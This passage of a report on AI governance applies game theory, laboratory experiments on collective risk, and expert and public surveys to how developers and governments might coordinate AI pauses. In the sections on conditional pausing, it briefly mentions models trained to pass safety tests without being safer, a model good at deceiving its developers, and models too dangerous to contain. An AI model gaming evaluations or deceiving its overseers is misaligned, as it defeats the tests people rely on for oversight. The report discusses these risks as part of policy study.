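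Bright lines are easier to hold than limits of degree. In the Second World War, the two sides refrained from using poison gas on each other's forces without much formal negotiation. A rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, whereas "no gas" needed no explanation. Similarly, in the Korean War, "no atomic weapons" was clearer than any limit on their size would have been. By this reasoning, a ban on a whole kind of AI system should be easier to maintain than a limit on its capability. If a number is unavoidable, it should be a round one. Someone who wants to raise a limit from 10^24 operations to 1.3 × 10^24 has to explain why the next request won't be for 1.5 × 10^24.

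Morris and Shin give a mathematical reason to avoid finely graded rules. In their example, two friends want to meet on a long street. They would prefer an outdoor bar at one end if it is dry and a restaurant at the other end if it is wet. One can see the weather, while the other has a forecast that is right 99% of the time. Their loss from missing each other grows with the square of the distance between them.

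Suppose the friend with the forecast plans to go to one end or the other. The friend who sees the weather allows for a wrong forecast and does best to stop 1% of the way from the end. The friend with the forecast responds by stopping about 2% from the end. Each adjustment brings the dry-weather and wet-weather meeting places 2% closer together, until they are the same place. The friends end up ignoring the weather, even though both know it almost perfectly. If they could choose only the bar or the restaurant, the forecast would be good enough for them to meet at one in dry weather and the other in wet weather.

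An AI agreement could fail in a similar way if it continuously adjusted the permitted speed of development to each side's own assessment of the danger. Using a few fixed speed levels would be safer.

Schelling warns that the only available focal point may be unfair to one side or needlessly inconvenient for both. In another of his games, one player had lost $16, the other had found it, and they had to agree on a reward without talking. All 15 players accepted a mediator's suggestion of $5, which had no particular justification. Whoever makes the first clear proposal can therefore have a great deal of power, and a leading AI company might use it to suggest a limit that its own next model would fall just under. A focal point also won't restrain an actor that would rather race than accept any of the available limits.

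### Agreeing on a rule instead of a probability

Suppose two governments disagree about whether to pause AI development, and each would lose 20 units from a pause. They could make a conditional commitment to pause only if a particular safety test gives a stated result. The sceptical government thinks this result is 5% likely, so its expected loss from the commitment is 0.05 × 20 = 1. The worried government thinks it is 60% likely, so its expected loss is 12. Both are below the 20 that each would lose by pausing now. The sceptical government can accept the commitment because it doubts that the pause will ever happen, while the worried government wants it because it expects the pause to happen if it is needed.

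Whether the promise is worth making depends on the test. Suppose the result appears 90% of the time if the danger is real and 2% of the time if it is not. The two predictions then imply risk estimates of about 3% and 66%. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 and a pause would prevent it, each government's expected losses are as follows.

| Policy | Sceptic's expected loss | Worrier's expected loss |
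|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 3.4 | 65.9 |
| Pause now | 20 | 20 |
| Pause if the test gives the result | 1.3 | 18.6 |
| Same rule, but the test misses half of real dangers | 2.4 | 39.7 |
| Same rule, but the pause comes too late half the time | 2.9 | 48.3 |
| Same rule, but 20% false alarms when there is no danger | 4.8 | 19.8 |

With a good test, both governments prefer the conditional promise to either pausing now or never pausing. By Bayes' rule, a result that triggered the pause would also raise the sceptic's risk estimate from about 3% to 61%, giving the sceptic its own reason to pause. A sceptic who thought the result meant little would instead want to break the promise once the pause was due, so the agreement would need penalties.

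A poor test gives either the worried or the sceptical government a reason to reject the rule, depending on how it fails. If it often misses real dangers, or detects them too late, the worried government would be better off with an immediate pause. If it often gives false alarms, the sceptical government would rather have no rule. Developers can also train a model to pass the test without making the model safer, which increases missed dangers. The sceptical government loses little from this, so the worried government has more reason to pay for good tests and check them.

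The worrier's choice also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If it meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the worrier would have an expected loss of 78 even with the good test, because the test sometimes misses the danger. The worrier would much rather pause now, but if the sceptic refuses, a conditional promise is still far better than no promise.

Conditional promises can also reveal what people believe. A company that calls a dangerous result almost impossible should expect to lose little by promising to pause if it occurs. If the company refuses, it may privately think the result is more likely than it admits. Or it may have a better reason, such as doubting the test or expecting its rivals to break the same promise.

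### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out how AI companies could make promises of this kind to each other. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
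3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer, perhaps with outside help, investigates the failure and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing and which models are similar. They want a high threshold because a pause is so disruptive, but not so high that developers miss a dangerous model. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". A sceptic and a worrier could both accept that wording while disagreeing about almost every actual case, so it is not yet a rule like the one in the example.

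They describe four ways to run the scheme.

| Version | What makes developers comply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Developers can ignore the pressure |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with financial penalties | A developer can pay the penalty and continue |
| Mutual auditor | One outside auditor tests everyone's models | Developers must trust it with great power |
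| Legal requirement | A regulator that can impose fines | Governments have to pass the law first |

Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor especially promising, as a compromise between what would be best for society and what developers might accept. The auditor could also notify all developers at once, which the electronic mail game suggests is an advantage. If a developer emailed its rivals one at a time, each might wonder who else had heard. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* shows that two players can coordinate if a mediator informs them both in the same way and messages rarely fail.

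To deter cheating, the penalty in a contract has to be larger than the gain from cheating. In the three-zone illustration, a developer that puts the risk at 30% gets 70 points from cheating and 45 from keeping its word, so a penalty below 25 would not stop it. A contract between competitors might also break antitrust law, and Alaga and Schuett suggest that agreements with a third party could avoid this problem.

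If each developer had its own auditor, a developer that had fallen behind might trigger a pause to catch up. A pause could also come too late, because a model that fails the tests may already be so dangerous that halting training would not contain it.

### Agreeing for different reasons

Conditional promises work when people disagree about what will happen. People can also agree on a policy while disagreeing about why it is right, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Such agreements are useful when a practical decision is urgent and the disagreement is unlikely to end soon. For example, the countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 did not first have to agree on where rights come from.

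AI policy is similarly divided between people who worry mainly about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people who worry mainly about much more powerful future systems. Both groups have reasons to study how companies might gain control of their regulators, or to make AI research more accountable. They can support such work without accepting each other's priorities, and politicians may find a united group harder to ignore than two quarrelling ones.

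A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% could support outside testing of AI models to prevent fraud and cyberattacks, while one that puts it at 40% supports the same testing to prevent a loss of control. Their agreement might not last if the tests showed that a model was safe for ordinary users but good at deceiving its developers, because the first government might want to release it and the second to stop it. The parties can postpone arguing about principles, but they still need to agree in advance on what to do when those principles would lead to different decisions.

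### Could common knowledge be enough without enforcement?

A more optimistic argument is that common knowledge of the danger could prevent people from building uncontrollable AI even if nobody enforced a ban. Most drivers would stop at red lights without the threat of a fine, because they expect cross traffic to have a green light. On this view, people who believe that dangerous AI is inevitable help make it so, because they see no point in holding back. The 71% calculation supports this part of the argument, since a developer that is sure its rivals will race will race too, however worried it is.

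The comparison with traffic lights works only for developers who would lose by racing alone, which in the three-zone illustration means those who put the risk above 55%. If two developers both put it at 30%, and this is common knowledge, each knows that the other is tempted to cheat, so they still need enforcement. Nuclear deterrence, another example of restraint through common knowledge, also depends on the threat of a severe penalty, in this case retaliation.

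The danger cannot be common knowledge while some of the people who could build the system don't believe in it. An open debate might instead make it common knowledge that one developer puts the risk at 5% and intends to race. The others would then have no reason to trust that developer.

Trust is harder when there are more rivals. Suppose a developer at 60% has ten rivals, and a single racer would do as much damage as in the two-player case. If each rival independently has a 95% chance of holding back, there is only a 60% chance that all ten will, so the developer races. To hold back, it must be 71% confident that all ten will too, which requires each rival to be nearly 97% reliable.

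Supporters of the argument accept that it works only if nobody who is able to build such a system also wants to, and that regulation may have to limit who is able, for instance by tracking advanced computer chips. If there are only a few capable developers and all of them are very worried, common knowledge might be most of what else is needed. Worried and unworried developers who have to deal with each other could more realistically aim for common knowledge of a rule. Even if one developer considers a test result 5% likely and another considers it 60% likely, both can know what each has promised to do if it appears.

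## Laboratory experiments on cooperation under uncertain danger

Models of coordination assume that people work out what is best for them and expect others to do the same. Researchers can test this by putting volunteers in a small version of the situation and paying them according to the result. Most experiments on shared disasters were designed with climate change in mind, but AI developers face a similar problem. In both cases, everyone can give up something to help avoid a disaster that would hurt them all, but each would rather the others did.

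### When everyone knows the risk

Manfred Milinski, a biologist, and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that reused the design, describes the rules. Six players start with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, players keep the money they did not contribute. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability they know from the start. Milinski's team ran ten groups at each of three probabilities.

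| Risk if the group fails | Average left per player if nobody pays | Left per player if everyone pays €20 | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, the players had good reason not to pay, because an equal share of the target cost more than it saved. At 50%, the cost and the saving were equal. At 90%, the players were in an assurance game, where paying €20 was the best choice for anyone who expected the others to pay too. Half of the groups still narrowly missed the target, so a high risk estimate that everyone shared made cooperation possible but far from certain.

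The break-even point is 50% because an equal share of the target is half of each player's money. If the target were €24, an equal share would be €4, and paying would be worthwhile at any risk above 10%. For the same reason, AI developers who doubt the danger could still adopt a safer design if it were cheap.

A higher risk may have less influence on people who are watching a rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants for a simulated AI race. In each round, a participant chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The more often participants chose unsafe development, the higher their own risk of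 a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not detectably change how often people chose unsafe development. Their general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so or if they themselves had fallen behind. The researchers had not planned these last two analyses, and the effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only some versions.

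In this game, a setback hurt only the participant who had taken the risk. The result still raises the possibility that an AI company would react more to a rival's latest release than to a new estimate of the danger.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Unlike Milinski's players, who knew exactly how much they had to raise, AI developers don't know how capable a system must be before it can cause a catastrophe. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) studies how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation.

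In one experiment, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought by anyone in the group paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

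Without a threshold, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, because a cheap chip costs its buyer 10 cents and brings the group 50 cents, but only 5 of those cents go to the buyer.

Suppose instead that the threshold is exactly 150 chips and everyone else buys 15. The last expensive chip costs a player 95 cents, after the 5 cents it pays back, and saves that player €15. The known threshold has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which buying the chip is worthwhile as long as the others do their part.

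If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 140 to 160, and the group is on course to buy 160, a player who buys one chip fewer adds only a 1 in 20 chance of disaster. That costs the player 75 cents on average and saves 95 cents, so every player is tempted to cut back, and the group is in a prisoner's dilemma again. If the range is only 145 to 155, each chip is worth €1.50 to its buyer, and cooperation can hold. Cooperation can hold as long as the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 16 chips.

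| Threshold | Value of the last expensive chip in preventing the buyer's loss | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the disaster. In the bottom three rows, almost every group was certain to suffer it. This failure cost the players a lot of money. With a range of 140 to 160, each player would have finished with €32 if everyone had bought 16 chips, compared with €20 if everyone had bought only the cheap ones.

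In an earlier experiment, published in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the size of the loss had little effect on cooperation, while uncertainty about the threshold caused it to collapse. The calculation above suggests that this is because an uncertain loss averaging €15 deters a player about as much as a certain loss of €15, whereas an uncertain threshold makes each player's own contribution less likely to matter.

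For AI, this suggests that people might cooperate without agreeing on exactly how bad a catastrophe would be, provided they all thought it would be bad enough. They would have more trouble if they didn't know where the danger began. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed limit of 10^24 operations, a developer could always correctly argue that one slightly larger model would add very little risk.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries have to create a penalty themselves when the natural threat is too uncertain to deter them. A small fine would be enough in their game. If the threshold lies somewhere between 140 and 160, a player gains only 20 cents by withholding the last chip, so a slightly larger fine would remove the incentive. The fine would have to exceed 80 cents if the range were 100 to 200. An agreed limit on AI training could work in the same way, with a penalty that starts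 at a known point even though the point where the danger starts is unknown, but somebody would have to detect violations.

### Can a late warning rescue cooperation?

Researchers may learn more about where the danger lies as they get closer to it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether such learning would help groups that started out uncertain. At the University of Western Australia, 240 people were given $40 each to play a ten-round version of Milinski's game. If a group missed its target, its members lost 90% of the money they had left.

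Some groups knew that the target was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through the game, some of these uncertain groups unexpectedly received a narrower range.

| What the group knew about the target | Average total raised | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
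| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

Part of the drop from 90% to 42% would occur even if contributions stayed the same, because $120 makes a group safe in the first case but gives it only a 50% chance of safety in the second. But the groups facing uncertainty also contributed less, especially in the second half of the game. The narrowest warning clearly raised contributions after it arrived, but its effect on the chance of avoiding disaster was not statistically significant, with only ten groups in each condition.

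Even after this warning, only two of the ten groups raised the $132, or $22 each, that would have guaranteed their safety. Most took a considerable risk by aiming for about $120, the middle of the range. AI developers who learned roughly where the danger began might similarly aim for the middle of the range instead of stopping at the safe end.

Uncertainty did less harm here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, where groups facing the widest range had almost no chance of avoiding the danger. This may be because players here could see and respond to each other's contributions over ten rounds, while Barrett and Dannenberg's players made a single purchase. The games also differed in other ways.

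All these players knew the odds. When told that the target was between $0 and $240, they also knew that every amount was equally likely. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, also ran groups that did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Every group that knew the exact threshold succeeded. Groups generally did worse under uncertainty, and worst when the odds were unknown too. They did better under uncertainty if their members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly. AI developers are most like the players who did not know the odds, since they have no agreed way to work out how likely each possible danger line is.

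### When players have different information

In the experiments described so far, players in the same group had the same information about the danger. Other researchers have given group members different information, which is closer to the situation in AI.

Cox and Stoddard had groups of three decide how much to contribute to a project that would bring either a high or a low return. Each player received a private clue about which it was, and then they could message each other. A player could gain by exaggerating the return so that the others would contribute more. Most messages were truthful anyway, and they influenced how much people contributed. When the researchers increased the reward for exaggerating, players told the truth less often and communication helped less. AI companies have much more to gain from misleading their rivals than these players did, so their statements about risk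 probably deserve less trust.

Knowing that someone has looked for evidence can help even if they don't reveal what they found. In Stangenberg and Xu's *You Know, So I Know!* (2025), two players each had 10 units of money and could contribute 0, 5 or 10. They shared a bonus of 30 if their contributions reached a threshold, which was equally likely to be 10 or 20. Pairs succeeded 27% of the time. When players could buy a private clue about the threshold that was 90% accurate, the success rate rose to 39%. When each could also see whether the other had bought a clue, it rose to 50%.

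Among pairs in which both players bought a clue, 54% succeeded when purchases were private and 69% when they were visible. Players tended to contribute more when they saw that their partner had bought a clue, and less when they saw that their partner had not. An AI company might therefore encourage rivals to cooperate by letting them see that it was running serious safety tests, without revealing the results. But the players in this experiment were trying to win a bonus together, whereas a company might reasonably worry that a rival's tests were also helping the rival get ahead.

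Access to more information can hurt cooperation. In *Selective exposure reduces voluntary contributions*, Innocenti and Rohde ran an online experiment with a large sample of Germans, who did not know whether contributing to a shared project was worthwhile for the group. Contributions fell when people could choose their source of information. Stangenberg and Xu also cite a 2024 experiment by Deb and colleagues in which groups of four tried to avoid a catastrophe. Groups were less successful when they could learn about the threshold, partly because members faced different risks and partly because they did not respond to the information as they should have.

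People may also decline to pay for information that would benefit everyone. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which learning where the threshold lies is never worth more to an individual than the cost of contributing. When buyers share what they learn with their group, cooperation becomes possible at lower levels of risk. False information reduces cooperation, especially if it comes from the best-connected members of a network. These results are a reason for AI developers to fund and publish safety research jointly, and to be especially careful about the sources everyone relies on.

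In these games, players disagree only because they have seen different clues. The experiments provide little evidence about how people behave when they start from different priors, as many in the AI debate do.

### Knowing what the other player knows

According to the theory of common knowledge, a public announcement should do more for cooperation than private messages with the same content. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* by asking participants to choose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a potentially higher one. Participants got the higher profit only if their partner also chose to work together, so this was an assurance game.

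Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports on four experiments involving 1,033 people. In the fictional scenario, some participants learned about the payoffs privately. Others learned from a messenger, who also told them that their partner had been informed. In the common knowledge condition, a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to everyone. Participants tried to work together more often in this condition than in the other two.

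*You Better Play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2012), an earlier experiment with a less clear result, used a weak-link game, in which two players each pick a number and the lower number limits what both can earn. Both do best if they pick 7, but picking 7 is a mistake if the partner picks 1. After some practice rounds, the researchers advised players to pick 7. Some saw the advice on their own screens, others also sent it to their partner and got a notice that the partner had read it, and others heard the experimenter read it aloud to the whole room.

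All three methods improved coordination compared with giving no advice. To the researchers' surprise, the messages between partners worked better than the public announcement. Perhaps players took the advice more seriously when they had passed it on themselves.

Both experiments suggest that people cooperate more when they have good reason to think their partner has heard the same thing, but full common knowledge may not be necessary. Two AI companies might build enough confidence to cooperate through direct messages that each acknowledges. In both games, however, the players already wanted the same outcome, and a loudspeaker announcement could not have created trust between players who would gain by cheating.

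### When players prefer different focal points

Companies and governments that want an agreement will often want different versions of it. In Schelling's heads-or-tails game, most players chose heads even when they would have earned more by matching on tails. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that conflicts of interest disrupt coordination more than Schelling's result suggests.

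In one game, two people who could not communicate each had to choose one of two Chicago skyscrapers, and both gained if they chose the same one. When both players would earn the same amount at either building, they often succeeded by choosing the more famous one. When one player would earn very slightly more at one building and the other player slightly more at the other, the building's fame helped them coordinate much less. Many pairs chose different buildings, even though they would lose far more by failing to match than by accepting the lower-paying building.

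*Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* tested whether people would try harder to coordinate if more money were at stake. They did when their interests were the same, but larger stakes did not help when their interests differed. The enormous stakes of AI may therefore not be enough to make rivals settle on an obvious limit if each prefers a slightly different one.

The players in these experiments could not talk to each other. Governments can negotiate for months and trade one advantage for another, so the experiments probably understate what governments can achieve. The results are more relevant to companies that hope to restrain themselves without negotiating, for example because they fear breaking antitrust law.

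### When any one player can act for everyone

In the weak-link game, one careless player can spoil the result for both. Lewis and colleagues ran eight experiments with 1,518 people on a similar problem, in which any one member of a group could cause a risky event. The members shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would be good. The researchers used economic games with ordinary volunteers and gave written scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers, judges and AI researchers.

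Lewis and colleagues found two opposing tendencies. People often went ahead when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, without allowing for what others might know. This is the mistake behind the unilateralist's curse. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes held back even when the event looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often overall.

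Fear of responsibility reduced this problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. This is somewhat encouraging for AI, since only a few companies can train the most capable models and everyone would know which of them had caused a disaster. The effect would weaken as more developers became able to build dangerous systems. Fear of responsibility would also do little to restrain a developer that considered the danger negligible, because that developer would not expect to be responsible for a disaster.

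### From volunteers to companies and states

The players in these games risked very little. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student a separate €20 that could not be spent in the game, so that nobody would lose money overall. Hurlstone's players took home an average of $20.15, including $10 for turning up. A government deciding whether to let a rival build superintelligence first might be much more careful or much more ruthless than these players, and experiments with such small stakes cannot show which.

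Most participants were students or other volunteers acting for themselves. Lewis and colleagues included policymakers and AI researchers, but people can answer a written scenario without bearing the consequences of a mistake. Companies and governments also decide through boards, lawyers, ministers and investors, who may correct or compound one person's error.

Players could easily check whether others had cooperated. In Hurlstone's game, the computer displayed every player's contribution after each round, and nobody could falsify it. AI companies can hide what they are training, so a company may miss real cheating or suspect cheating that isn't happening. But players in most of these games could not sign contracts, hire inspectors or punish cheats. Real negotiators can, so they may succeed where groups of students failed.

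Most of the games also lasted only a single session. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* analyses two longer experiments, run in Spain in 2018 and 2020, in which groups of six played one round of a collective-risk game each day for 28 days. But an AI agreement might have to last for years while companies change their leaders, governments lose elections and the technology improves.

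The AI problem is also harder than most collective-risk games, in which contributions add up and generous players can make up for selfish ones. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that simple communication helped cooperative players to persevere when their group had fallen behind, while committed free riders ignored it. The paper suggests that climate negotiators may achieve more by building on existing goodwill than by trying to persuade sceptics. That advice is less useful for AI if a single sceptical developer can build a system that endangers everyone.

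## Surveys and forecasting studies: how far estimates differ and whether they move

Researchers ask people to estimate the risk from AI because they can't set the risk and tell people what it is, as they can in an experimental game. A few have also checked whether debate or new evidence brings the estimates closer together.

### How wide the spread is

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Their report, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives the answers to three versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

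| Version of the question | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI cause a catastrophe | 5% | 16.2% |
| They cause one within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes one | 10% | 19.4% |

The averages are well above the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

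The answers also depend on the wording. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the third version of the question, which names that cause, should get a lower number than the first, which doesn't. Instead, its median was twice as high, perhaps because naming a cause makes the event easier to imagine. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when Grace and colleagues asked about the full automation of every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

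A single probability can also hide how much someone doesn't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. One side definitely has a star, and three more might have one. A person who is asked how confident they are of rolling a star could reasonably answer 1/6, counting only the side they know has one. They might answer 4/6 if asked whether a star could come up. Two people who know the same things about AI could therefore report very different risk estimates if one counts only the dangers they consider established and the other counts all those they cannot rule out.

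More recent surveys have asked mainly about AI's power and its effects on society. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 50% a year earlier, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Their concern was not necessarily about catastrophe. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, the most common fear in every state was that AI would take people's jobs.

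People who work on AI expect much more of it than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff in August 2026. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, against 5% of American workers.

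The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. According to a Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ more in their experience of AI than in their theories of the labour market. If so, the public might move towards the staff's view as it gains similar experience of AI. When the pollster put the same questions to 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%.

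The comparison has some weaknesses. Anthropic's staff chose to work there and may profit if its technology succeeds. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left those answers out, so the public figures describe only people willing to guess. The survey covered AI's abilities, adoption, independence, time savings and effects on re-employment, but not the risk of catastrophe, which a person who expects rapid change in all of these could still put at 1% or 50%.

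### Two attempts to close the gap by debate

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The rules encouraged them to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other participants' forecasts.

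According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and the two groups' beliefs hardly converged.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive project with 22 people, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed about AI risk. The institute's report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes the eight weeks of work in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts whom the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Because the organisers selected for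 disagreement, the size of the gap between the groups is not evidence of how common either view is.

Participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

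The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but the concerned group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics', down from about 330 times. Debate may not have caused this change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

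Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. The two sides may have started from different priors, although the result does not strictly prove this, because Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that people with a common prior can repeat conflicting estimates for a long time before they agree. Different priors are still a simpler explanation, and they fit how the participants reasoned. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The groups also disagreed about how far to trust an argument with many theoretical steps.

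### When the forecasts came due

If debate doesn't narrow the disagreement, events might. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these with the forecasts. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress AI made on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, while the experts had given it 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. An observer who had trusted both groups equally, and judged them only on that result, would now favour the experts by nearly 4 to 1.

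That observer should be slower to accept the experts' estimates of catastrophe. Across all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as weapons and clean energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. People who did well on these questions were about as worried about long-term dangers as people who did badly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but neither beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. That rule can't be used for AI catastrophe, because there is no trend to extend.

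Superforecasters have raised their estimates of how important AI will be. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public through a panel called LEAP. In mid-2025 and again in April–May 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results for the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap between them by about half.

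The two groups now also agree closely about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. In both groups, the median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Such medians hide wide disagreement among the experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their early forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

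Even these forecasts may underestimate the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time would be ones that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

People who already expected rapid progress have come to expect it even sooner. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates only slightly earlier. When everyone revises in the same direction, the gap narrows only if the sceptics move further than the worried, as the superforecasters did on LEAP's ten-point scale.

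In the spring 2026 survey, 69.8% of superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. Superforecasters now expect more powerful AI than they did before, but these figures give little sign that they have become more afraid of it.

### What the two sides disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) looked for where optimistic and pessimistic arguments about AI diverge. The study used several AI models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has had many guests from the AI industry. The models broke each argument into its premises, including unstated ones. The conclusions conflicted in 82% of the 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk that were compared.

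For each conflicting pair, the models identified the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. The table compares how often each type of premise was a root disagreement with how often it would have been if people disagreed about every type equally.

| Type of disagreement | Example | Share of roots | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Could many well-behaved AIs make a disaster recoverable? | 40% | 29% |
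| Forecast | Will AI improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? | 26% | 11% |
| Factual | Does the history of countermeasures apply to disasters that allow no second chance? | 19% | 39% |
| Values | Which outcomes are desirable? | 11% | 17% |

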